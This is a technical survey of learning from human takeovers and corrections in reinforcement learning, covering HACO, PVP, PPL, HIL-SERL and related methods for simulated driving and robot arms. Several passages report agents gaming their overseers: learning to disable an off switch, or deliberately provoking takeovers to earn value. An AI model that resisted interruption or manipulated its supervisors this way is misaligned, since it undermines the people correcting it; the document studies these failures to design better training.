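These proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions may become increasingly frequent, but they must still let the agent take its own actions often enough. A perfect Blocker violates the assumption that every action is tried, because it never lets a catastrophic action through. Q-learning that updates only the values of executed actions would then never correct an overestimate of the blocked action's value, and the agent could keep proposing that action forever. HIRL's penalty discourages the agent from doing so.

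*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions. The paper's "virtual" Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, is on-policy but ignores overrides, as off-policy Q-learning does, so the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning does not determine how an agent responds. Ordinary Sarsa takes future overrides into account but ignores the possibility of one at the current step, and it may have no stable solution to converge to. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, adapt fully to overrides.

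An agent can do worse by ignoring changes to its actions. In one of Langlois and Everitt's grid worlds, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink it because they did not account for the later loss of control, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. In another grid world, where a supervisor could interrupt the agent, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, but ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. A designer can make Q-learning avoid the whisky by recording the action the agent chose instead of the random one that replaced it, which makes the randomness part of the environment.

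For safety overrides, penalizing the chosen action has worked well in practice. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of recording overrides on a simulated drone, using a program that checked every action against a model of the drone's motion. Results were averaged over five learning algorithms, with ten runs each. Penalizing the chosen action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action instead lowered performance when the program replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, but helped when it substituted the nearest safe action. Two of the five algorithms were on-policy and so poorly suited to crediting executed actions.

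Crediting the agent's chosen action without a penalty carries another risk when the overseer performs well. If a driver takes over after the agent makes a mistake and earns a high reward, an update that credits that reward to the mistake can teach the agent to provoke takeovers.

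## Proxy value functions learned from driving takeovers: HACO and PVP

In HIRL, the agents learned what to avoid from a person's blocks, but they still needed the game's score to learn how to play. Such a score is hard to design for driving because it must balance progress, comfort and caution. A driver who takes over already makes these trade-offs, so HACO (2022) and PVP (2023) use takeovers as the only teaching signal. Both train a *proxy value function*, a Q-function whose targets come from the takeovers instead of a task reward. The policy then learns to choose the actions with the highest proxy values.

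### HACO: pushing two values apart

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) introduced the first of these methods, HACO, in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. A person at a steering wheel watches an agent drive a simulated car and presses a paddle to take over. At each step of a takeover, the computer records the person's action a_h and the action a_n that the agent proposed. HACO trains its critic to minimise

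I · [Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)]

with I = 1 during a takeover, as before. This lowers the value of the agent's action and raises the value of the person's. TD learning, with the reward left out, carries these values to earlier states. HACO also gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions, so that it explores whatever the person permits.

With only these terms, the agent learned to exploit the person. The critic estimates values for the mixed behaviour policy, in which a person rescues the car, so the agent has little reason to avoid needing rescue. In a test, it drove straight at the edge of the road to force takeovers, and without the person it never reached its destination.

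HACO therefore trains a second critic to predict the cost of future takeovers, which the policy tries to keep low. Each takeover incurs a cost at its first step only:

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (|a_n| |a_h|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors. Suppose an action is a pair (steering, acceleration), with positive steering to the left, and the person steers left and brakes with (0.5, −0.5). If the agent wanted to accelerate straight ahead with (0, 0.5), the cost is 1.71. If it was already steering left and braking with (0.3, −0.4), the cost is 0.01. The formula ignores the size of the actions, so the cost is zero if the agent steers and brakes in the same proportion as the person, even if it does both much too gently.

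This leniency helps when the person reacts late. By the time the takeover starts, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed cost of 1 would penalize the correction. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed cost, the agent learned to stay at the starting point. They also found that training with a few long takeovers worked less well than training with many short ones, and led to a success rate of only 39.7%. They ran some of these variants only once.

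Training with the full HACO method took 30,000 steps and about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for 8,316 of those steps. The agents then reached their destination in 83% of drives on roads they had not trained on. SAC, an off-policy actor-critic method with a hand-designed reward, reached 82% after a million steps. There were about 2,760 crashes during SAC's training, compared with 30 during HACO's.

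However, the HACO agents drove slowly and often yielded at intersections. Li and colleagues attributed this to the takeovers, in which people usually slowed the car to get it out of danger. The agent saw people drive mostly in emergencies, and it learned their caution along with their skill.

### PVP: labels of 1 and −1

HACO's first loss has no minimum, because the critic can always push the two values further apart. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng and colleagues developed next, gives each action a fixed target instead:

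L_PV = I · [ (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)² ]

The person's action gets the label 1 and the overridden action gets −1. A steering angle is continuous, so the critic interpolates between the two labels, and the actor can follow the resulting slope from its own angle towards the person's.

A second loss applies TD learning to all transitions, including those where nobody intervened:

L_TD = (Q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))²

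This is the ordinary TD error without the reward. Setting every Q-value to 0 would make this error zero, so all the information comes from the labels.

In the van example, let the discount factor be 0.9 and suppose the agent passes through states 1 and 2 without a takeover. In state 3, the agent selects the action of driving straight, but the person takes over and steers left.

| State | Action | Source of the target | Target |
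|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Steer left (person) | Label | 1 |
| 3 | Hold straight (overridden) | Label | −1 |
| 2 | Agent's action, leading to state 3 | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Agent's action, leading to state 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |

If another action in state 1 leads to a part of the road with no labels nearby, where values are close to 0, the agent prefers the action worth 0.81. In practice, the person's transitions also enter the TD loss, which can pull the value in state 3 somewhat below 1. Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so at ten steps per second, a label of 1 is still worth about 0.5 when carried back seven seconds.

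The −1 label does not spread in this example because the TD target uses the best action in state 3. In the continuous-action version, the actor supplies the next action, so a low value can spread until the actor learns the person's correction.

The proxy values, which do not predict reward, are highest where a person has shown what to do and fall with distance from there. States leading up to a takeover therefore also have high values, which does no harm once the agent can make the correction itself.

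### Why 1 does not work as a reward

Ordinary Q-learning with a reward of 1 whenever the person acts cannot give the overridden action a matching penalty, because that action's outcome is unknown. The agent would therefore receive only a reward for every step under human control.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a ten-step takeover is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.5

and driving well without help is worth nothing. An action that provokes the takeover one step later is worth 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.9. When Peng and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, the agent kept misbehaving so that the person would stay in control, and it learned nothing useful however much the person helped.

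PVP's labels set the Q-value directly, whereas a reward would add to it at every step. The target is 1 for the person's action, whether the takeover lasts one step or a hundred, and −1 for the action the person overrode. Unlike HACO, PVP has no separate penalty for takeovers.

### The link to conservative Q-learning

HACO's first loss comes from *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a method for training on a fixed set of recordings. CQL counteracts the overestimation of untried actions, seen in the DQfD example, by lowering the values of actions the policy might choose and raising the values of recorded ones. HACO and PVP use the person's action in place of the recorded one.

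Multiplying out PVP's loss shows how the two are related:

(Q_h − 1)² + (Q_n + 1)² = 2(Q_n − Q_h) + Q_h² + Q_n² + 2

where Q_h and Q_n are the values of the person's and the agent's actions. The first term is twice HACO's loss. The squares penalise large values, so the push weakens as the values approach 1 and −1.

This matters when people give extreme commands, as gamepad users tend to do by pushing the stick all the way to one side. Under HACO's loss, the values of such actions keep growing and the agent quickly learns to copy them. In tests by Peng and colleagues, HACO agents reached their destination in 35.5% of drives when the person had used a steering wheel, 13.9% with a keyboard and 0% with a gamepad. PVP agents did so in 80.8%, 85.7% and 92.0% of drives, respectively.

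### Keeping rare corrections and a calm supervisor

As the agent improves, takeovers become rarer, so random batches would contain fewer of them. PVP keeps the person's and the agent's transitions in separate buffers and draws half of every batch from each buffer. Without this, the agent could forget how to pull away at the start of a drive even after several demonstrations, because each demonstration lasted only a moment.

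PVP also removes the random variation that agents usually use to explore, because human supervisors found noisy steering exhausting to watch and hard to correct. Their takeovers replace some of this exploration by bringing the car into states the agent would not have reached alone.

Peng and colleagues tested these choices in CARLA, a city-driving simulator in which the agent saw a bird's-eye view of the road.

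| Version | Human-controlled steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | 6,600 | 73% |
| With task reward added | 4,400 | 47% |
| Without balanced buffers | 2,800 | 33% |
| Without the agent's own transitions | 4,200 | 33% |
| CQL loss instead of fixed labels | 8,000 | 27% |
| Random variation in the agent's actions | 12,300 | 20% |

The scores of the reduced versions are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests that each version was tested on 15 drives. The difference between 47% and 33% would then be two drives. The last version also replaced the underlying algorithm, TD3, with SAC, so random variation may not explain the whole drop.

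Adding the task reward did not help in MetaDrive, the simulator used for HACO, either. Success fell from 85.7% to 75.5%. Peng and colleagues suggested that the reward might not match what people want. The reward's scale may also have contributed. A successful drive earns a total reward of about 350, so Q-values that predict reward would be far above the label of 1. Jiang and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch when PVP did poorly in their Atari tests.

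Removing the TD loss had a much larger effect, cutting success in MetaDrive to 22%. Most of PVP's benefit therefore came from spreading the labels to other states.

### Driving results

The main experiment used 50 MetaDrive scenes for training and 50 others for testing. A person supervised with a keyboard during training, and the agents drove alone in the tests. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) is an imitation method that gives extra weight to takeovers. TD3 and SAC learned from a hand-designed reward without human supervision.

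| Method | Total steps | Human-controlled steps | Crashes in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 85.7% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 13.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | – | 2,760 | 82% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | – | 1,740 | 70% |

PVP's main advantage over SAC is that it is less demanding to train, since the difference in final success is small compared with the variation between SAC runs. PVP agents averaged 0.90 crashes per test drive, more than TD3's 0.47, so their higher success rate does not mean they drove more safely.

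In CARLA, PVP agents reached a 73% success rate after 24,000 training steps, or about half an hour. IWR reached 60%, and TD3 had a success rate of 0% after a million steps. In a driving task built on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, PVP needed 16 minutes and 20,000 steps, of which a person controlled 1,200. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to do about as well. PVP also solved a grid-world task that DQN failed, in which the agent had to open a door between two rooms.

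These scores somewhat overestimate how well a newly trained agent would do, because Peng and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at several points in training and reported the best score. If 20 versions all had a true success rate of 80% and each made 50 test drives, the best would score about 90% by luck. Every experiment used the same procedure, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking. The results for the rival human-supervised methods and most of the ablations include no measure of variation, apparently because each was run only once.

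Five students with driving licences and video game experience also rated, from 1 to 5, the agents they had trained. PVP averaged 4.8 for both following the person's intentions and performance, compared with 4.0 and 3.7 for IWR. For freedom from stress, PVP scored 4.7, IWR 4.5 and HACO 2.3. Each student used the methods in a random order so that practice would not favour any one method.

### Repeating the comparison elsewhere

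HACO's results differ greatly between its own paper and the PVP paper, even though all three HACO authors also worked on PVP. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Tianjin University provide a more independent check. In *From Learning to Mastery*, they tested PVP against their own variant, H-DSAC, using a steering wheel and 50,000 training steps. The table shows MetaDrive success rates across the papers.

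| Experiment | Device | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO paper, 2022 | Wheel | 4% | 64% | 83% | – |
| PVP paper, 2023 | Keyboard | 4.5% | 46.5% | 13.9% | 85.7% |
| PVP paper, 2023 | Wheel | – | – | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| H-DSAC paper, 2025 | Wheel | 30% | 70% | – | 80% |

Across three runs by the Tianjin group, PVP again had a higher success rate than IWR, but its lead shrank from 39 percentage points to 10. PVP needed only 15,700 human-controlled steps, compared with 37,100 for IWR. The evidence is therefore stronger for PVP's saving in human effort than for its large advantage in success rate. HACO's results vary so much between experiments that a single run is weak evidence of its performance.

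H-DSAC replaces each proxy value with a probability distribution, described by a mean and a spread. Labels of 1 and −1 still set the targets. H-DSAC reached 83% in the simulator, too close to PVP's 80% to show a clear improvement.

The group then trained a real vehicle on campus roads among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Training took 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is nearly three hours, though the paper reports about two. Takeovers became rarer, then more frequent at around 50,000 steps, when the traffic became more complex. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its training route alone, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on. The paper reports no success rate over repeated trials.

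### PVP4Real: training a mobile robot in fifteen minutes

On a physical robot, even 40,000 steps is a lot. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, shortened training to 2,000 steps with a version called PVP4Real. It keeps PVP's two critic losses and adds an imitation loss to the actor:

L_actor = −Q(s, π(s)) − I · log π(a_h | s)

The first term raises the proxy value of the action the actor chooses, and the second makes the person's action more likely. Staying close to the person's actions is less of a disadvantage for PVP4Real than for DAPG, because PVP4Real has no task reward from which to learn that another action is better.

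A wheeled delivery robot learned to move along a corridor using colour and depth images from its camera. The same robot and a four-legged one also learned to follow a person at about four metres, using the output of a program that located the person in the image. The 2,000 steps correspond to about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. For comparison, the experimenters cloned a policy from about 2,000 steps of human control. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per test.

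| Robot and test | Cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled: clear corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Wheeled: fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Wheeled: person walking nearby | 45% | 90% |
| Wheeled: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Wheeled: follow a left curve | 60% | 80% |
| Wheeled: stop when the person stops | 45% | 85% |
| Legged: follow a left curve | 60% | 100% |
| Legged: follow a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

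Nobody had demonstrated the sharp turn during training. The robot running the cloned policy lost sight of the person and turned the wrong way, probably because the policy's training recordings rarely showed the person leaving the camera's view. The takeovers in PVP4Real included these moments, so the robot could learn to recover from them.

These tests show that the method is practical on real hardware, but they do not isolate the effect of the proxy values. An imitation method that also collected takeovers, such as HG-DAgger, might have learned many of the same recoveries. In MetaDrive, PVP4Real needed fewer takeovers than the original PVP over eight runs. A trained policy, instead of a person, supervised those runs and took over whenever it assigned the agent's action a low probability.

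### Learning when to ask

PVP requires a person to watch throughout training. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces AIM, which reverses PVP's labels to let the agent decide when it needs help. AIM gives the person's action a label of −1 and the agent's action a label of 1 if the two differ by more than a set amount. A high value therefore means that a person would probably object to the action.

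After some initial drives under normal supervision, the agent asks the person to take over when the value of its intended action exceeds a threshold. The person stays in control until the agent's proposed actions are close enough to the person's. TD learning can raise the values of the steps leading up to a mistake, so the agent can ask before it makes the mistake. As its actions come to match the person's, fewer of them receive the label 1 and it asks less often.

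Cai and colleagues report that AIM improved takeover cost and learning efficiency by 40% over ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger requests help when copies of its policy disagree, but this disagreement can remain high where the agent already drives well and be low where the agent is confidently wrong.

### Correcting states the car never reached

PVP spreads a correction back to the states before a takeover, but it has no data on what would have happened next if the person had not stepped in. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with a prediction of the car's path. Its method, PPL, does not use a value function.

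Every ten steps, or once a second, the program predicts where the car will go if it repeats its current action, and displays the path on the screen. The person takes over if the path leads to a crash. Suppose this happens 20 metres before the van, and the prediction has the car at 18, 16, 14 and 12 metres over the next four steps. PPL records a preference for steering left over holding straight in the current state and in each of the four predicted ones. It then trains the policy with

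L = −log σ( β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃) ) − log π(a_h | s)

where s̃ is a current or predicted state, s is a state in which the person acted, σ is the sigmoid function and β is 0.1. If the policy considers both actions equally probable in s̃, the first term is 0.69. It falls to 0.49 when the person's action is 100 times as probable as the agent's. The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning.

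The person never chose an action at 12 metres, so PPL assumes that the correction from 20 metres still applies. This becomes less plausible closer to the van, where the car might have to brake hard. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on how far the agent's return can fall short of the person's. The bound grows with the number of wrong preferences and with the difference between the states in the training data and those the agent visits. Predicting more steps ahead increases the number of wrong preferences but reduces the difference in states. In MetaDrive, four predicted steps worked best.

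Five people then trained agents in MetaDrive for 10,000 steps. Each method had five runs.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |

PPL took about 12 minutes. PVP reached over 80% in the earlier experiments, but with four or five times as many steps. This result therefore shows that PPL learns faster, but not how the two would compare after longer training.

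In further tests, a trained policy replaced the person and took over by the same rule for every method. PPL still did better than PVP in MetaDrive, reaching 80% after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56% after 10,000. Displaying the predicted path therefore cannot account for all of PPL's advantage. In a simulated table-wiping task, PPL reached 80% with 200 expert-controlled steps, while PVP reached 58% with 2,300.

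Both parts of the loss were necessary. With 10,000 steps and the simulated expert, PPL succeeded in 81% of drives, compared with 42% without the preference term and 4% without cloning. An agent that only imitated the expert's action in the predicted states succeeded in 36%, so it also had to learn which action to avoid. Replacing the simulator's prediction with a simple model of the car's motion, in which all other traffic stands still, lowered success only to 78%. Cai and colleagues tested PPL only in simulation, where other road users are more predictable than on a street.

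### When the person is wrong

PVP gives every human action the label 1, including a late swerve or an unnecessary stop. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that poor corrections damage learning. They also bounded how often the shared car violates the person's intentions during training. The expected discounted number of violations is at most

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

where κ is the rate at which the person misses a bad action, ε is the rate of bad actions while the person drives, and ψ is the intervention rate. With κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.74. It applies only while the person is supervising and guarantees nothing about the finished policy.

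The assumption that people give good corrections is a strong one, since *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people's corrections to a simulated robot were often suboptimal. A task reward could reveal such errors, but PVP doesn't use one. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) therefore combines human guidance with reward. It first learns a driving policy from human guidance through proxy values, then adds a second policy that learns from reward. The car switches between the two policies based on its confidence in each, so it can drive differently from the person where experience supports a better way.

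## Corrections stored in the replay buffer: HIL-SERL

PVP needs its labels of 1 and −1 because it has no task reward. Many assembly jobs have a simple task reward, because a camera can show whether a part is in its slot. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained real robot arms with such a reward while a person corrected them. Their system, HIL-SERL, stores each correction as an ordinary transition, without special labels. It has no imitation loss, so corrections affect the policy only through the Q-values that the critic learns.

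### From demonstrations to takeovers

Each task gets its own policy, which the experimenters train in three stages:

1. **Reward.** They steer the robot by remote control and record about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. A classifier trained on the camera images then gives a positive reward when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy was at least 95% on every task that used one.
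2. **Demonstrations.** They record 20 to 30 successful attempts and store them in a *demonstration buffer*.
3. **Training with takeovers.** The policy controls the robot at ten actions a second. A person can take over at any step with a 3D mouse, a knob that moves and turns in every direction, and then return control.

A second buffer, the *RL buffer*, collects all the transitions from stage 3. Only the steps under human control also go into the first buffer.

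The person intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

### RLPD: half of every batch from each buffer

HIL-SERL learns with RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), an actor-critic algorithm from Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. RLPD draws half of every batch from the prior data, here the demonstration buffer, and half from the RL buffer. In simplified form, it minimises

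L_critic = [ Q(s, a) − (r + γ Q(s′, a′)) ]²

L_actor = −Q(s, a_π) − α · H(π)

where a′ and a_π are actions that the current policy chooses in s′ and s. H(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are, and α sets the size of the bonus for variety.

Neither formula depends on who chose the recorded action a, so a correction that leads to a high-value state raises the value of the person's action, and the actor moves towards it. The overridden action gets no update. PVP would label it −1, but HIL-SERL's agent has to try it later and fail to learn that it is bad, so the person must sometimes let the agent fail without intervening.

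Adding recorded data to an ordinary off-policy method often works badly because the critic's overestimates of untried actions can grow without limit. RLPD prevents this with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the critic so that no Q-value can exceed the size of the network's final weights. Ball and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robot-hand tasks with only 22 human demonstrations. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any task. RLPD also trains several critics and can make many updates per environment step, so that rewards spread quickly through the human data.

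The equal split was not critical, but when Ball and colleagues tried other proportions, they found 50% the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance. Putting all the data into one buffer made learning slower or less stable. They ran these tests with recorded data and no live corrections.

### How often the learner sees a correction

Suppose the RL buffer holds 20,000 transitions, including 500 corrections, and there are 2,000 demonstration transitions. Each batch has 256 transitions, 128 from each buffer. The table compares three ways of storing the corrections.

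| Corrections stored in | Corrections in an average batch | Chance that a batch contains any of one particular ten-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| RL buffer only | 3.2 | 6% |
| Demonstration buffer only | 25.6 | 40% |
| Both buffers | 28.8 | 44% |

Each correction is stored twice, so it is sampled nine times as often as one of the agent's own steps. Nearly all of this increase comes from the copy in the demonstration buffer. If the RL buffer grows to 100,000 transitions and the person adds no more corrections, the first row falls to 0.6 per batch, while the second stays at 25.6. Adding new corrections, however, leaves less room in each batch for old ones.

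*Res-HIL* (2026) keeps HIL-SERL's double storage but only learns adjustments to a fixed imitation policy.

Equal sampling ignores how useful each transition is, which *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises as wasteful. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the E2HiL method instead selects transitions by their estimated effect on the randomness of the policy. E2HiL has not clearly outperformed HIL-SERL. In the experiments for *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, E2HiL peaked at 90% success on a real USB-insertion task after 3.7 hours, while HIL-SERL reached 100% after 5 hours. On a simulated assembly task, E2HiL reached 10% and HIL-SERL reached 100%.

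### Why long rescues inflate the values

Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success. These takeovers cause the critic to overestimate values, particularly early in training, and can make learning unstable.

Suppose a robot tilts a memory card while inserting it. Five steps later, a person takes over and completes the insertion in another 30 steps, earning a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.97, the person's first action is worth 0.97³⁰ = 0.40. The critic has no data on what the robot's own action would have led to at that point, so it may give that action a similar value. TD learning then passes the value back to the tilt, which appears to be worth up to 0.97³⁵ = 0.34, even though the attempt would have earned 0 without the person.

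The estimate falls if the robot later repeats the mistake and fails without help, but nothing lowers it if the person always completes the task. A short correction, in which the person straightens the card and hands back control, is safer because the reward then depends on whether the robot can finish the task.

Luo and colleagues describe their early takeovers as long and sparse, and say that shorter ones were enough once the policy had improved.

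*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on five real-robot tasks. For attempts that succeeded after a takeover, it compared HIL-SERL's Q-values for the robot's earlier mistakes with the discounted reward that followed. The Q-values were too high on all five tasks, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the task. Because that reward includes the effect of the person's rescue, the critic's overestimate of what the robot could have achieved alone was probably larger.

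PACT trains a small model on the demonstrations to estimate progress through the task. If progress drops before a takeover, PACT lowers the TD targets for that stretch. The reduction depends on how much higher the critic's value is for the robot's action than for the person's at the moment of takeover. PACT also adds a loss that pulls the policy towards the corrective action. After 30 minutes of training on a block-insertion task, the policy succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the change to the targets and 80% without the extra policy loss.

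*Max-Q Selective Imitation* gives nearly the opposite diagnosis. HIL-SERL's TD target uses the action the current policy would take next, so while the policy is weak, a successful correction gets too little credit. The paper's method fits the critic directly to the rewards that followed each recorded action. It reached 99% on the USB task in 30 minutes. It also plans several actions at a time, but a version without this planning still reached 96% in an hour, a fifth of the time HIL-SERL took.

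However, Luo, Wang and colleagues, who developed ReF-HIL, point out that recorded rewards also credit mistakes that a person later repaired. So a critic that learns faster from rescues is more exposed to this problem, which PACT tries to correct.

### Results on twelve tasks

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested each final policy in 100 trials without human help. The table gives results for nine of the twelve tasks and the averages across all twelve.

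| Task | Training time (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mounting the top of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
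| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block from a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| **Average of all twelve** | – | **49.7%** | **100%** | **9.6** | **5.4** |

A policy that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but HIL-SERL's lead on most tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

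For ten of the tasks, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger. Luo and colleagues first cloned a policy from as many demonstrations as HIL-SERL had received, then ran it for the same number of episodes, with roughly the same number of interventions per episode. For the Jenga and pan tasks, where intervening is difficult, the baseline was plain behaviour cloning from 50 and 200 demonstrations. Without those two tasks, the baseline's average rises to 54%.

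The amount of human help was therefore similar, but HIL-SERL also learned from the reward and from thousands of its own steps, which HG-DAgger does not use. The comparison shows the benefit of adding reinforcement learning to corrections, but it does not test whether storing corrections in the replay buffer works better than using them in, say, the policy loss. During training, HIL-SERL's intervention rate fell to zero, while HG-DAgger still needed frequent help.

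HIL-SERL's policies are faster because discounting makes an earlier reward worth more. The discount factor for the memory card task was 0.97 per step. At ten steps a second, success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23, while success after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.08. Training a policy to imitate a person doesn't reward it for finishing sooner.

The training times include pauses, resets and computation. The memory card task took 90 minutes to train, but its 32,000 steps account for only 53 minutes of movement. On several tasks, including the timing belt, a person also had to reset the parts by hand after each attempt, and the intervention rate does not include that work.

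Luo and colleagues trained the robot on the Jenga task without corrections because each attempt lasts two seconds, too short for a person to step in usefully. They supplied 30 demonstrations and let the robot practise. A person judged each attempt in place of the classifier. The robot mastered the task in 10,000 steps, or about 500 attempts.

### What the corrections contributed

On three tasks, Luo and colleagues also removed the corrections and tried other methods. To compensate, they provided 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20.

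| Method | Human data | Memory card | Dashboard | Pan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 20 demonstrations, corrections where practical | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL without corrections | 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL without human data | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IBRL | 200 demonstrations | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| Residual RL | 200 demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| DAPG | 200 demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
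| Diffusion policy | 200 demonstrations | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| Behaviour cloning | 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |

IBRL combines a cloned policy with one that learns from reward, and residual RL learns adjustments to a cloned policy. Diffusion policy is an imitation method that can represent several ways of doing a task.

On the memory card and dashboard tasks, corrections helped more than using ten times as many demonstrations. Like DAgger's labels, corrections show the robot how to get out of situations that its own policy has led it into. On the pan task, demonstrations alone were enough.

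Luo and colleagues attribute HIL-SERL's lead over the other methods to the way RLPD uses human data without tying the policy to it. The table only partly supports this. None of the rival reinforcement-learning methods received corrections, so the fair comparison is with HIL-SERL without corrections, which averaged 49% over the three tasks, more than DAPG's 33% but less than IBRL's 57%. An imitation-based method that had also received corrections might have come much closer to 100%.

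### The rest of the system

HIL-SERL also depends on engineering that makes the learning problem easier:

- **Vision.** The camera images pass through a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the robot does not have to learn to see from scratch.
- **Controller.** On most tasks, a controller running 1,000 times a second pulls the arm towards the commanded position like a damped spring. It limits how far away that position can be and so caps the force, which lets the robot try random actions while touching a circuit board.
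- **Gripper.** A separate critic, trained like DQN, chooses whether to open, close or hold the gripper, because a continuous policy handles such choices poorly.
- **Workspace.** The arm's starting position varied by only 2 to 4 cm on most tasks and 8 cm at most. On three tasks it did not vary at all. Positions are relative to where the arm starts, which helps the policy cope when the target moves.

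The ablations changed only the human data, so they do not show how much each of these parts contributed. The engineering was not enough by itself, because training failed completely without human data. The robots recovered when experimenters moved the motherboard during insertion or forced the grippers open, but the paper gives no success rates for these tests. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the starting conditions widely or test the policies in unstructured surroundings. The SiLRI experiments later found weaker results in wider workspaces.

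Other laboratories have had mixed results with HIL-SERL. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, its success rate averaged 58% over five tasks, ranging from 85% at pressing a toaster's lever to 10% at moving a part from one peg to another. PACT averaged 82.5% and needed less training time. In the ReF-HIL experiments, HIL-SERL's success rate was between 0% and 16.7%, and it did worse than HG-DAgger on all five tasks, whereas the original experiments found that it did better.

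Both groups used HIL-SERL as a baseline for their own methods, on different robots, and may have tuned it less carefully. Training time may also explain part of the gap. ReF-HIL needed about an hour at most, whereas most of the original HIL-SERL runs lasted one to two and a half hours. But Liu and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for more than 140 minutes on the peg task and got only 10% success. Both groups used pretrained vision networks and 20 demonstrations per task, so these do not guarantee the original success rates either.

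## An imitation loss whose weight depends on the state: SiLRI

Adding an imitation loss to a method like HIL-SERL would let corrections train the policy directly, but a loss with a fixed weight can keep the policy from performing much better than the person. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore vary the weight by state in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*. Their method, SiLRI, imitates people closely in states where they act consistently and relies on the task reward in states where they don't.

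The SiLRI paper illustrates the idea with 20 demonstrations of hanging a Chinese knot, an ornament made of cord, on a hook. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their actions varied widely in states that required precision. The robot can learn the pick-up quickly by copying it, but copying the precise part would teach it a mixture of different and often clumsy movements.

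### ConRFT: the same weight in every state

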